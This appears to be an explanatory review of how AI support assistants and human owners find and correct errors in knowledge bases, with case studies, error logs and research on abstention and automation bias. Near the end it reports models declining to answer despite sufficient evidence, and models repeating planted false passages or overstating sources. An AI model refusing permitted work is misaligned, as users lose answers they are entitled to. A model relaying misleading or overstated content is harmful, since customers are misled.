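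The before-and-after test measures whether better documents led to better answers. Masoero started with 231 matched pairs and excluded those where the agent had been highly confident at first, which left 35. Judges preferred the new answer in 71.4% of these. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

The agent also answered the same questions again, after the system had used the engineers' replies to find what was missing from the documents. This made some improvement almost certain, so it is a little surprising that the judges still preferred the old answer in ten of the 35 pairs. Masoero hasn't yet tried the harder test of asking new questions on the same subjects.

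The cause of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. Masoero checked the edit history to confirm that the repairs came after the system found the gaps, but this check covers only the gaps with labelled changes. Only one person, the paper's author, did the human audit that supported the judges' verdict, although they didn't know which answer was which.

More than 90% of the gaps were missing entries, so the trial is much better evidence about filling gaps than about correcting wrong articles. Filling a gap is usually safer because the assistant had no good answer to lose, whereas an edit to the refund article could replace a correct deadline with a wrong one.

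One example shows how much the system still depended on people to notice a problem. A user asked whether a technical document was out of date, because it didn't mention a newer method. The agent correctly explained how the document related to two others but recorded no gap. It recorded one only after the user replied that a note linking the documents would save other people the same search. The agent then drafted the note, and an engineer approved it.

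### CHOIR, where the lab director decides

In *CHOIR*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in four university research labs for a month in the summer of 2025. CHOIR is a chatbot in Slack, a workplace messaging service. It uses the lab's documents to answer students' questions about matters such as required courses and travel money. If the documents don't contain the answer, it shows related passages instead of guessing.

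Any member of the lab can ask CHOIR to turn a conversation into a proposed entry. The lab director then sees the proposed change next to the existing text and can apply, edit or decline it.

Students and directors asked the chatbot CHOIR 107 questions, and it answered 45 (42%) from the documents. Most of the other 62 pointed to gaps that somebody could have filled. The directors updated the documents 38 times, but only 11 of those updates went through the chatbot. They made the other 27 by editing the documents directly, which one director said was more convenient.

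As at Amazon, most of the work was adding new material. The 38 updates added 1,994 words and removed 96. One student noticed that CHOIR gave the wrong code for a required course and sent a correction, but the study contains few other clear examples of false entries.

CHOIR's main weakness was that the person who could fill the gaps never heard about most of them. In three of the labs, students asked most of their questions in private messages, often because they were afraid of looking foolish. CHOIR let them share questions with the lab, anonymously if they wished, but they shared only 11 of 95. Two directors wondered whether anyone was using the chatbot and were surprised to learn how many questions their students had asked.

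In the fourth lab, students asked all their questions in a public channel, and the director made 19 updates, half of the total. This director had started with almost no documents, so there was a lot to add. But another director who had started with none made only one update in the month, and most questions in that lab were private. Two labs are too few to show that public questions lead to more updates, though it makes sense that directors fill more gaps when they can see them.

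Letting a person make the final decision therefore works only if the system also reports to that person what is missing. CHOIR left it to the students to report gaps. It could instead have sent each director a list of subjects it couldn't answer questions about, without naming the students who asked. One student suggested a weekly summary of this kind, and another wanted the right to keep a question out of it. Even without names, a director of a lab with four students may well guess who asked about late stipends.

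Students were also reluctant to propose changes. Only three tried, starting five updates between them. Some worried that a mistake would stay in the documents and mislead everyone after them. An assistant wouldn't share this fear, which helps when an article needs correcting but is a risk when the assistant is wrong.

Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the updated documents were more accurate, or compare CHOIR with an ordinary shared document. One of the four labs belonged to one of the researchers. The study is more useful for explaining why people don't report gaps than for judging how good the edits were.

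### ARIA, where experts supply rules and the model retires old ones

In Vigil, the same system writes new entries and removes old ones. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called ARIA that divides these jobs between people and a model. The payment service TikTok Pay uses ARIA to check whether a new user is the same person as someone on a watchlist. This task differs from answering customers' questions, but ARIA also relies on stored rules that can go out of date.

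ARIA first makes a provisional decision, then answers a set of questions about its own reasoning, such as whether it has the knowledge the case requires. If its confidence is moderate or low, it asks a human expert, unless it has reached its fixed limit on questions. The expert can give the right answer, explain it, or supply a new rule.

When a new rule arrives, ARIA searches for similar rules and compares them. If the new rule replaces an old one, ARIA marks the old one as superseded and records which rule replaced it. If the two conflict but it's unclear which applies, ARIA marks the old one as potentially outdated and can ask the expert to settle the conflict. ARIA therefore usually decides which old rules to replace, although the expert decides what the new rule says.

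For each new case, ARIA ranks the stored rules by

score = validity × e^(−λ × time since last check) × relevance.

Validity is 1 for a valid rule, a set weight for a potentially outdated rule, and 0 for a superseded one. λ determines how quickly a rule loses weight as it ages. A superseded rule stays in the records but always scores 0, so ARIA no longer uses it.

Marking an entry as superseded is better than deleting it, because a person can see what happened and reverse it. But it could still be the wrong change for the shop's 30-day rule. If a new 14-day rule covers only purchases from 1 October, the 30-day rule still applies to earlier ones, so the assistant should give the old rule an end date instead.

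The formula can also make ARIA more likely to use a rule after marking it as potentially outdated, because marking the rule resets the date of its last check. Suppose a rule's age had reduced its score to 0.3 for a given level of relevance, and the weight for potentially outdated rules is 0.5. Marking the rule would raise its score to 0.5. Keeping a separate date for when a person last confirmed the rule would avoid this.

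He et al. tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in chronological order, of which 156 were true matches. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the underlying model. The researchers loaded the fixed knowledge base in advance with as much expert knowledge as ARIA could gather from 1,000 questions, and never changed it. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | True matches found (of 156) | Other cases wrongly flagged (of 11,690) |
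|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 110 | About 4,050 |
| Fixed knowledge base | 130 | About 2,970 |
| ARIA, 1,000 questions to experts | 139 | About 2,310 |

ARIA did better than the fixed knowledge base, but part of the gain probably came from choosing which cases to ask about. A further test isolated the treatment of old rules and showed a modest but useful gain from retiring them. With 100 questions to experts, ARIA found 130 true matches. Without the step that detects and resolves conflicts, it found 125 and wrongly flagged about 345 more cases.

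The researchers treated the human experts as always correct, so the test couldn't show what happens when an expert supplies a wrong rule. They acknowledge that inconsistent or mistaken guidance could reduce ARIA's accuracy. They didn't report how often ARIA marked a rule that still applied as superseded.

### AI Knowledge Assist, where the company chooses

*AI Knowledge Assist* (Laskar, Bouvier Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Dialpad, a call-centre software company, has built to write a knowledge base from recordings of old calls. A language model reads the transcript of each call and extracts general questions with the answers that staff gave. Software groups similar questions, and the model then writes one or more entries for each group. A company can add these entries to its knowledge base directly or send them to a knowledge manager for approval.

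The researchers tested the system on calls from 20 companies. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged 91.4% of the recommended entries acceptable. The F1 score, which also accounts for acceptable entries the system missed, was 91.8%, compared with 79.6% for a version that used a small Gemini model.

An "acceptable" entry had to match what staff said in the call. If an employee told a caller that the refund window was 30 days when it was 14, an entry that repeated the mistake would count as acceptable. The score therefore measures how well the system records what staff say, and a company still has to check whether its staff are right.

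Even entries that look faithful can differ from the original. In the paper's example, a staff member says that customers can return unused goods within one month of purchase, and the system rewrites this as 30 days. A customer who buys something on 1 March then has one day less to return it. A knowledge manager might not notice the change without the transcript.

The system can also introduce contradictions. Its instructions allow the model to keep different answers to similar questions if it can't merge them. This may be right when the answers apply to different products. But if one staff member said 14 days and another said 30, both figures could enter the knowledge base.

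Laskar and colleagues propose that the knowledge base later update itself. If a new call contains a question unlike any existing one, the system could add an entry. If the question is familiar but the answer differs greatly from the stored one, the stored answer may be obsolete. They didn't test this, and it would probably work poorly on the refund article. "You have 14 days to return it" and "You have 30 days to return it" differ by one number, so a measure of general similarity could easily treat them as the same answer.

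Two of Dialpad's scientists also reviewed entries from 100 conversations. They approved 107 from the main system and 98 from the Gemini version. The paper doesn't give the number they rejected, so the approval rates are unknown. The researchers didn't compare companies that added entries directly with companies that used a knowledge manager, which would have been the most useful comparison for anyone choosing between the two methods.

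### OpenAI's support staff

OpenAI (2025) describes support staff who help improve the system as they answer customers. They flag good and bad conversations, which become test cases that run continuously on the live system. They also contribute to the knowledge base and the company's policies, and can propose software that recognises new kinds of problem.

Test cases are a useful addition to a corrected entry. If the shop turned one of its "30 days" conversations into a test with 14 as the right answer, it would quickly find out if the old figure came back, for instance from a forgotten page of Christmas tips. But the test can also go out of date. If the shop later extended the window to 21 days, the test would mark a correct answer as wrong until someone changed it, so the content owner should update the tests along with the article.

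In its article, OpenAI gives no error rate, escalation rate or figure for how often staff correct an entry, and it doesn't explain who approves changes to the knowledge base. An engineer at the company says that they know when the model shouldn't answer, but the article includes no measurement to support this. OpenAI handles millions of support requests a year, so it could probably produce better evidence than any of the smaller trials, but the article describes a working method and promotes the company's products.

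### SAMI, where the user decides

SAMI is an AI agent that helps students on an online master's course at Georgia Tech meet each other. It reads their introductory posts, stores facts such as their location and hobbies, and suggests people with something in common. More than 11,000 people used it over ten semesters, and they often asked it to correct what it had stored about them.

Kim, Islam and Goel gave SAMI a way to make these corrections in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (2026). For example, if SAMI has stored Seoul as a student's current city and the student replies that this is wrong, SAMI works out which step of its process caused the error, changes the record, and explains to the student what it did.

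This arrangement needs no content owner because students are the best authority on where they live. A shop could use it for a customer's shoe size. It wouldn't work for the refund window, because a customer has no authority over the policy and may gain money by changing it.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20 cases they built from real student data. SAMI revised the record correctly in 18 and succeeded at every step in 15. Most of the failures were in diagnosis. In five cases, the researchers had added an invented fact to the record. SAMI removed it every time, but correctly identified the source and type of error in only three. SAMI can remove an invented fact without knowing how it got there, but a wrong diagnosis could leave the cause in place, and SAMI might then make the same mistake with the next student.

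The messages in the test were deliberately short, such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary analysis with more detailed messages, SAMI handled all 20 cases correctly. An assistant that is unsure what a user wants to correct could ask. The researchers planned to introduce the method in a course of more than 500 students in spring 2026, but their published results cover only the constructed cases.

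### Which arrangement works best?

These studies can't show whether an assistant or a person makes better decisions about a knowledge base, because no two tested the same task or measured the same thing.

| System | Who has the last word | Task | What the main result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil | The assistant | Cloud support | Answers that a language model judged correct |
| Amazon's system | An engineer | Support for an internal testing service | How often judges preferred the new answer to the old one |
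| CHOIR | The lab director | Questions in research labs | Questions answered and documents updated |
| ARIA | Experts on new rules, usually the model on old ones | Watchlist checks | Cases classified correctly |
| AI Knowledge Assist | The company chooses | Call centres | Entries that match what staff said |
| SAMI | The user | Introducing students to each other | Constructed cases handled correctly |

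Vigil's 59.1%, for example, is the share of answers that were correct, while Amazon's 71.4% is the share of comparisons in which the new answer won. A winning answer can still be wrong, so Amazon's higher figure doesn't show that human approval works better.

Comparisons within a single system are more informative. Both Vigil and ARIA did better when they could revise or retire old entries than when they could only add new ones. The two systems do different work and give people different roles, so the result may apply to other systems too. An organization that lets its assistant add entries should probably also have a way to remove them, whoever decides which ones to remove.

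The volume of changes also limits the choice. Vigil collected about 880 entries a day. At two minutes each, approving them would take about 29 hours a day, or nearly four full-time reviewers. Amazon's system found about two gaps a day, which one engineer could easily review. A company with Vigil's volume might ask people to approve only the riskiest changes, using criteria like those for low-risk edits.

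The most important missing figure is how often an edit makes an entry worse. ByteDance could estimate this for Vigil without reviewing all 272,325 entries. Its experts could check a random sample of 400 to estimate the share of wrong entries to within about five percentage points. They could then compare the old and new text in a similar sample of entries that Vigil had updated or deleted.

A company could compare the two arrangements directly by randomly assigning several hundred suspected faults to one or the other. The assistant would publish its corrections to half of them immediately, and would need a content owner's approval before publishing the rest. The company would then count the wrong edits in each group, the wrong answers customers received in the meantime, and the hours people spent on reviews.

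## What should be recorded, and what should users be told while a fault is open?

A company needs a record of wrong edits and misled customers to count them, and a suspected-error log provides one. For each suspected fault, the log holds the evidence, the name of the person who received the report, and that person's decision. It also shows which entries are in doubt, and the assistant needs that information before it answers the next customer.

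### A record for the refund article

Suppose the shop's 14-day window applies to purchases from 1 October, and the assistant first compares the help article with the official policy page on the morning of 16 October. By the end of the month, the record might look like this:

| Field | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Entry and version | "Returning an item", version 7 |
| Question | "How long do I have to return these shoes?" |
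| Answer given | 30 days from purchase |
| Conflicting evidence | Official policy page, 1 October: "14 days for purchases from 1 October" |
| Suspected cause | Outdated entry; the model gave the same answer when it received the article directly, so the search wasn't at fault |
| Conversations affected | 200, from 1 to 15 October |
| Owner | The returns manager, who received the report at 9:10 on 16 October |
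| Interim measure | Since 9:10 on 16 October, questions about the refund window go to staff |
| Decision | 18 October: the article is wrong; version 8 gives 14 days for purchases from 1 October and 30 days for earlier ones |
| Check afterwards | 18 and 25 October: ten wordings of the question all get the right answer; a search for "30 days" also found the page of Christmas tips, which now has its own record |

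The version number lets the shop later identify which customers got an answer from the old text. The record should contain a copy of the conflicting passage as well as a link, because the policy page may change again before anyone reads the report.

The 200 conversations are an upper limit on the number of people misled, because some of those customers had bought their shoes in September and did have 30 days.

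The assistant can fill in every field down to the interim measure, but the content owner makes the decision. The record should keep the suspected cause separate from the decision because the owner may disagree. If the owner finds that the article was right, the record should show that. Otherwise the assistant may report the same mismatch the next day, and the shop can't work out what share of the assistant's reports are false alarms.

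A record that ends with "fixed", like most of those in Amazon's trial, isn't very useful because it doesn't show what changed. The last field should instead describe a test that somebody can repeat.

The log can also include the steps between the question and the answer. *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant for Tencent's data-processing platform. The assistant stores its reworded version of each question, the evidence it selected and its final answer. Engineers can use these to see whether a failure came from the search or from another part of the system.

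### One report for each cause

If the assistant sent a report for every doubtful answer, the returns manager would receive 200 reports about one article. Reports should be grouped by cause, since similar complaints can come from different faults. Two customers may read "30 days", one because of the refund article and the other because of the Christmas tips page. If the shop put both complaints in one report and closed it after correcting the article, the tips page would still mislead customers.

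Shen and colleagues give an example from technical support, in which an error message appears when a program expects a number and finds something else. In one ticket, the cause was a database column of the wrong type; in an older record, it was unexpected characters in the data. The system kept one record for the message but listed the two causes as separate branches, so that an engineer who ruled out one would still check the other.

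The same fault can also affect answers to differently worded questions. "Can I bring these boots back after three weeks?" has few words in common with "what's the refund deadline?", but the assistant answers both from the same entry. The assistant can simply group answers that used the same version of an entry and conflict with the same piece of evidence. The group should keep a link to each conversation so that a person can split it if the assistant has combined two faults.

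### Walker: sorting by what is missing

Walker, the agent that checks staff replies at a company's referral programme, has the most detailed published procedure of this kind. According to Stoianov and colleagues, it labels each factual claim in a reply as supported, partly supported, not found or not checked. It then identifies what information is missing for claims without full support, and groups those that lack the same information. For each group, it reports to the editor the number of claims and conversations, along with five typical examples of the gap in the documents.

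In one reply, a staff member had said that a promotion's status would update within 96 hours, but Walker couldn't find this rule. The report explained that the missing rule was about the status update, not the deadline for paying the reward, which an editor could easily have confused with it. The editor then added one sentence to the relevant page.

Editors first look for the missing information. If it is already in the knowledge base, Walker missed it and they don't need to write anything. If another company document contains it, they add that document. Otherwise, they ask the responsible team what the rule is and write it down. Walker then checks a new set of conversations, and the process repeats until Walker finds nothing new.

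In the largest run, about 2,190 claims lacked full support:

| What was missing or unclear | Claims |
|---|---|
| A customer's own records | About 1,130 |
| A general rule or instruction in the documents | About 580 |
| Guidance on how staff handle cases, such as whether they can reconsider a decision | About 480 |

If the company had sent all of these to the person who writes its help articles, roughly three-quarters would have needed a different kind of work.

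In a test on 100 examples, Walker found 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of its flags were correct. Stoianov and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms so that Walker would miss fewer gaps. Analysing the report took about one working day, and they estimated that revising the documents took another five.

The share of checked items with full support rose from 60.0% in the pilot to 75.9% after the revision. Some of this rise may have causes other than the revision, because each run used different conversations and the researchers changed Walker's instructions along the way.

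Walker has no label for a claim that the knowledge base contradicts. If one of the shop's staff wrote "14 days" and the article gave 30, the claim would probably count as "not found", and an editor might add a second entry without correcting the first. A shop that copied this design should add a "contradicted" label.

### SiriusHelper: sending each ticket to an owner

Tencent's system starts from tickets, the requests that its assistant couldn't resolve. A language model labels each one with the system and module it concerns, the type of request, a summary, keywords and the actions that staff took. Software then estimates which of nine common causes, such as missing knowledge, explains the assistant's failure. It calculates a score for each cause:

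score = P(cause) × P(action 1 | cause) × P(action 2 | cause) × …

P(cause) is how common the cause was among past tickets. Each later term is how often staff took that action when the ticket had that cause. Dividing each cause's score by the sum of all nine scores gives its probability. If the highest probability is above 0.8, the ticket goes automatically to the owner for that cause; otherwise, a person decides where to send it.

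In the paper's example, a cause explains 30% of past tickets, and the three actions on the new ticket occur in 80%, 30% and 25% of that cause's tickets. The score is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.018. The software would route this ticket automatically only if the other eight scores added up to less than 0.0045.

The formula assumes that the actions are independent of each other once the cause is known, which is often false. Suppose two causes are equally common, and each of three actions is three times as likely under the first cause as under the second. The formula gives odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%, which is high enough to route the ticket. But if staff always take those three actions together, they count as one piece of evidence. The true odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, so a person should have made the decision.

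The system also turns old tickets into written troubleshooting procedures. It first discards tickets where the problem is unresolved, comes and goes, or has only a temporary workaround. This filter might have stopped ByteDance's Vigil from storing the workaround that engineers expected to need for less than a day. The system then writes several drafts from the same ticket and accepts one only if the drafts agree closely enough on the cause. Comparing drafts is a sensible way to catch details the model made up, but it won't catch a mistake that staff made in the original ticket.

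Shen and colleagues report about 20.8% fewer tickets since the launch in September 2025, after adjusting for growth in the platform's use. The study had no control group, and the figure reflects everything the assistant does, so we can't tell how much the routing contributed. The paper doesn't report how often automatic routing chose the right owner. There is better evidence for the written procedures. On 100 difficult past cases, the assistant's accuracy was 73% with them and 63% without, although experts had written some of the procedures by hand.

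### The Error Book: turning mistakes into rules

The Error Book belongs to a system that uses a language model to compile source documents into a wiki. *Retrieval as Reasoning* lists five parts of an entry: the error, its root cause, a rule to prevent it, a way to verify the repair, and whether the entry is open or closed. The rule goes into the model's instructions for later pages. One such rule forbids links to pages that don't exist.

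For the shop, a useful rule might be "if a policy has a start date, include the date in the help article". It would stop the assistant from replacing 30 days with 14 for customers who bought their shoes in September, and it would also apply to delivery charges and guarantees.

The researchers measured the Error Book's value by removing it and asking 500 questions from each of three test sets. The F1 score, which here measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, fell by 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points. The researchers removed the rules and the automatic repairs together, so the test doesn't show which helped more.

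Most of the recorded errors had little to do with false information. Across four wikis, links to missing pages made up 29% to 64% of the errors, and badly formatted references 19% to 29%. Facts that the cited source didn't support made up 6% to 13%, and contradictions between pages 2% to 7%. If a source document gave an outdated figure of 30 days and the wiki copied it accurately, checking the wiki against the source would not reveal the problem. The Error Book is therefore a better model for monitoring an assistant's own edits than for finding outdated policies.

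Closing an entry can also bring the error back. The system closes an entry when its error stops appearing, but only open entries supply rules to the model, so closing one removes a rule that may have been preventing the error. The shop could guard against this by keeping a test question for each closed entry and asking it again after every major change.

### What to tell the next customer

Between the report on 16 October and the decision on 18 October, about 27 more people will ask about refunds. The assistant has five main options.

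| Interim answer | What the customer might read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| As before | "You have 30 days." | The customer has no reason to check |
| With a warning | "You have 30 days, but this may have changed." | The customer may have nowhere better to check |
| Both versions | "Our help article gives 30 days. A newer policy page gives 14 days for purchases from 1 October. We're checking which is right." | The customer must plan around two deadlines |
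| Withhold | "We can't confirm the refund deadline today." | The customer leaves without an answer |
| Hand over to staff | "A colleague will confirm your deadline." | Staff need time, and may use the same wrong article |

A general warning is the weakest of these options, except for answering as before. It leaves customers to check the answer themselves, and they would probably look in the same help centre. If the shop uses a warning, it should at least name the doubtful fact.

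Showing both versions is more helpful because the assistant can add advice that satisfies both, such as "If you return the shoes within 14 days, you'll meet both deadlines." This works for many disagreements about dates and limits, but not when one page tells customers to use form A and the other form B. Showing both versions would be a poor choice if the second came from a confidential draft, or if an official policy page had already settled the matter.

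When the shop hands a customer over to staff, it should also send the staff the record of the fault. Otherwise they may open version 7 of the article and repeat the 30-day figure.

The best choice depends on how likely the fault is. If a staff reply costs $3 and a wrong answer costs $5, as in the earlier example, sending users to staff is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 60%, while reporting to the owner is worthwhile at 1.5%. Between those figures, the assistant should usually keep answering and add the advice that is safe under both versions, which costs almost nothing. If a wrong answer would cost $500, the 60% threshold falls to 0.6%, so questions about a doubtful allergy page should go to staff on almost any real evidence of a fault.

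### Can the model choose the interim answer?

The easiest way to get these answers would be to instruct the model to admit when its sources are missing, wrong or contradictory. Recent experiments suggest that this works fairly well for missing information but poorly for wrong or contradictory information.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. In one question, a student asked about a degree, an English test and a grade average, but the material might not mention the grade. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the missing parts, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one instruction to answer only from the material and admit what it didn't cover reduced these figures to 0% and 6%.

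The study was a pilot with 30 cases, all by one person, but its method is useful for a help centre. If a customer asks about refunds, delivery and sizes in one message, the assistant should withhold only the refund answer, and the experiment shows that models can do this. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

Other tests of missing information are less encouraging. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. Even the better models chose it less than 40% of the time. The format may have encouraged guessing, since the other options still looked plausible.

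Models can also be too cautious. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 25.9% of the time when it had enough evidence, compared with 21.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.0% for a large Qwen3 model. Claude Sonnet 4 was also notably good at declining when evidence was missing, but this may be partly because it declined more often in general. HoMe's refusal gate also discarded many good answers.

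A wrong article is harder for a model to deal with than a missing one. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) took passages that answered a question and replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Anne Archer for the singer Tami Lynn. Three small models received the altered passage with four others that didn't contain the answer, and were told to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. They answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. With the same instruction, they answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing.

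Setiawan also tried other instructions and two extra checks. The last column shows how many questions each method declined, out of those the model could answer correctly from good evidence.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about declining | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Decline if the evidence is insufficient | 41.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| Reason step by step first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
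| Compare with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The first three methods did badly because they check at most whether the passages contain enough information, and the altered passage contained enough. The last two did better by using the model's memory, but they lost a third to a half of the good answers. They would also help little with the shop's refund window, which is unlikely to be in the model's memory. One of the three models, Phi-4-mini, gave no answer from memory to 95% of one set of questions, and comparing answers on that set barely changed the result, from 13.6% to 13.0%.

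Setiawan tested only models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, at least on public facts.

When sources contradict each other, the model at least has the evidence. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well answers reflect such disagreements. The method splits an answer into short claims and compares each with every source. A claim counts as conflicting if one source supports it and another contradicts it. If one of the shop's pages gives 30 days and another gives 14, "You have 30 days" would count as conflicting, but a claim that reported both pages' figures would not, because each page supports part of it.

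In one study, three models answered 100 questions using contradictory web pages. About half of the claims in their answers were conflicting, and asking for more balance made little difference.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Balanced answer requested | Stronger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

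These were questions of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. A model might find it easier to report two different refund windows. Models also seem to be much better at recognising a conflict when that is their only task. Given a claim and a set of documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified 90.1% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the other cases.

It therefore makes sense to separate deciding how to respond from writing the response. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) estimates how much the sources disagree, then uses the result to choose whether to answer directly, explain the disagreement or decline. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) chooses among the same three options, but uses the model's internal calculations before the model writes anything. This worked better than instructions across 16 models, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't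 see those calculations.

Once a fault is in the log, ordinary software can look up the status of each article that the search returns, so the shop doesn't need the model to detect the fault. If version 7 of the refund article is under suspicion, the software can replace it with the approved interim answer.

The customer should see that answer exactly as the shop wrote it. Even with the added instruction, Mohammadi's models sometimes overstated the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5. A stricter judge found added claims like these in 17% of the covered parts for Claude Haiku and 19% for Llama. A model paraphrasing "this may have changed" could easily drop the "may", or the whole warning.

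### Correcting people who already have the wrong answer

Correcting the article doesn't help the 200 people who have already asked, but the shop can use the log to find them. The log identifies the faulty version and the dates when the assistant used it, so the shop can search its conversation records for answers from version 7 between 1 and 15 October, exclude those about September purchases, and write to the customers who received the rest.

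Users should be told quickly. Suppose everyone asked on the day they bought their shoes, at about 13 a day, and all of them intend to wait. When the owner decides on 18 October, the 14-day window has already closed for the roughly 40 people who bought on 1, 2 or 3 October. The other 160 can still return their shoes if they hear in time, but each day's delay adds another 13 who can't. Telling the first 40 the true deadline won't help them, but the owner could honour the 30 days the assistant promised them, and should record that decision so that staff apply it consistently.

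The shop should normally wait for the owner's decision before it writes to anyone. If the article turned out to be right, a correction would mislead customers, who might rush to return shoes for no reason. Safety advice is an exception. If a page about nut allergies is in serious doubt, it is better to tell earlier readers at once to avoid the product, and apologise later if the page was right.

The shop can write only to people it can identify, so it has to store personal data. It doesn't know in advance which article will turn out to be wrong, so it would need a contact address for every conversation. If the help centre handles 10,000 conversations a month and keeps addresses for 30 days, it will hold about 10,000 at any time in case it needs to reach 200 people. A leak could reveal who had asked about a debt, an illness or a late payment.

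Most of this risk comes from data that a correction doesn't require. The shop needs the conversation's number, the version of each article used, the date and a contact address, but not the full conversation. It can store the addresses separately and let staff look them up only after an owner has confirmed a fault. The suspected-error log should contain conversation numbers instead of names, and its question field should leave out private details, so "I can't wear these shoes after my foot operation, how long do I have?" becomes "How long do I have to return shoes?"

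Stoianov and colleagues replaced names, contact details and customer numbers with invented ones before sending data to outside models. Shen and colleagues had privacy concerns about their logs, so they used open language models instead of other companies' closed ones, although their assistant still uses Google to search the web. Masking these details works well for sorting faults by cause, since the cause doesn't depend on who asked. But the shop needs the customer's real address to send a correction, so it must keep that address somewhere.

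How long the shop should keep a customer's address depends on how long the answer could cause harm. A customer who was promised 30 days has little use for a correction after day 30, so the shop can delete the address then. Advice on cancelling a yearly contract may matter for a year. Even if the law requires some logs to be kept longer, the shop may be able to remove the addresses from them.

The shop can't write to customers who never sign in, but a dated notice on the refund page would reach those who return to it. The assistant could also offer to email customers if an answer later turns out to be wrong, and store an address only for those who accept. The shop would then store much less data, but many people would probably decline the offer because they expect the answer to be right.

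## Do the people who receive the reports catch the errors?

A report helps only if the content owner reads it and makes the right decision. Owners may dismiss a correct report or approve a wrong correction.

Recipients may also have too many reports to read. Semnani and colleagues ran their contradiction detector, CLAIRE, on Wikipedia. At the rates they measured, a knowledge base of 10,000 facts would produce about 629 reports, of which about 329 would identify real contradictions. If each report took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 105 hours, including about 50 hours on false alarms. This is only an illustration, because a company's documents may contradict each other much more or much less often than Wikipedia's articles do, and the ten minutes is a guess.

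The first audit would probably take the most work. After that, if 5% of the facts changed each month and the assistant remembered which flags the owner had already dismissed, it would send about 31 new reports a month, or five hours' work.

### Warnings that people dismiss

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings because so many are false or unimportant. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* because many studies had reported that doctors often override these warnings.

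*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions between 2019 and 2021. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found an override rate of 92.2% for 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020.

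Overriding an alert is often the right decision, so these rates are less alarming than they look. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a review of 382 alerts, of which only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher overall. Still, a doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right 93% of the time, which makes the habit easy to learn.

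Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. The most common reason doctors gave in the Saudi hospital was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Some presumably did what they said, while others may have chosen whichever reason closed the window fastest.

People may also dismiss the few warnings that matter. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers clinics affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the alert system was set up to leave out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011, a far higher share than in the two hospitals above. But of 496 overrides the researchers examined, 158 were inappropriate, and some of these put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 people who overrode alerts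 most often, so it probably overstates the problem among their colleagues.

A content owner is in an easier position than a doctor, because the owner can read reports at a quiet time, while an alert interrupts the doctor in the middle of a prescription. But the share of false alarms matters in both jobs. If every report only just met the break-even threshold for the refund article, an owner who closed them all unread would nearly always be right. The cost formula doesn't include the harm from teaching an owner to close reports unread.

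### Corrections that people accept

An owner who does open the report may trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that resembles a content owner's job. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, and participants had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures and deliberately put errors in some of them. Participants had everything they needed to check the figure on the same screen, including the table and the rules for which emissions count.

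| Planted error | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong row or column | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The last kind is the most worrying for a help centre. If the assistant proposes "14 days" for the refund article but leaves out the condition "for purchases from 1 October", the owner may see 14 on the policy page too and approve the edit. The owner would be much more likely to notice a wrong number, such as "41 days".

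Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so the results can't separate the effect of automation bias from that of the task's difficulty. But people with more favourable attitudes to AI let more errors through, so trust seems to have played a part.

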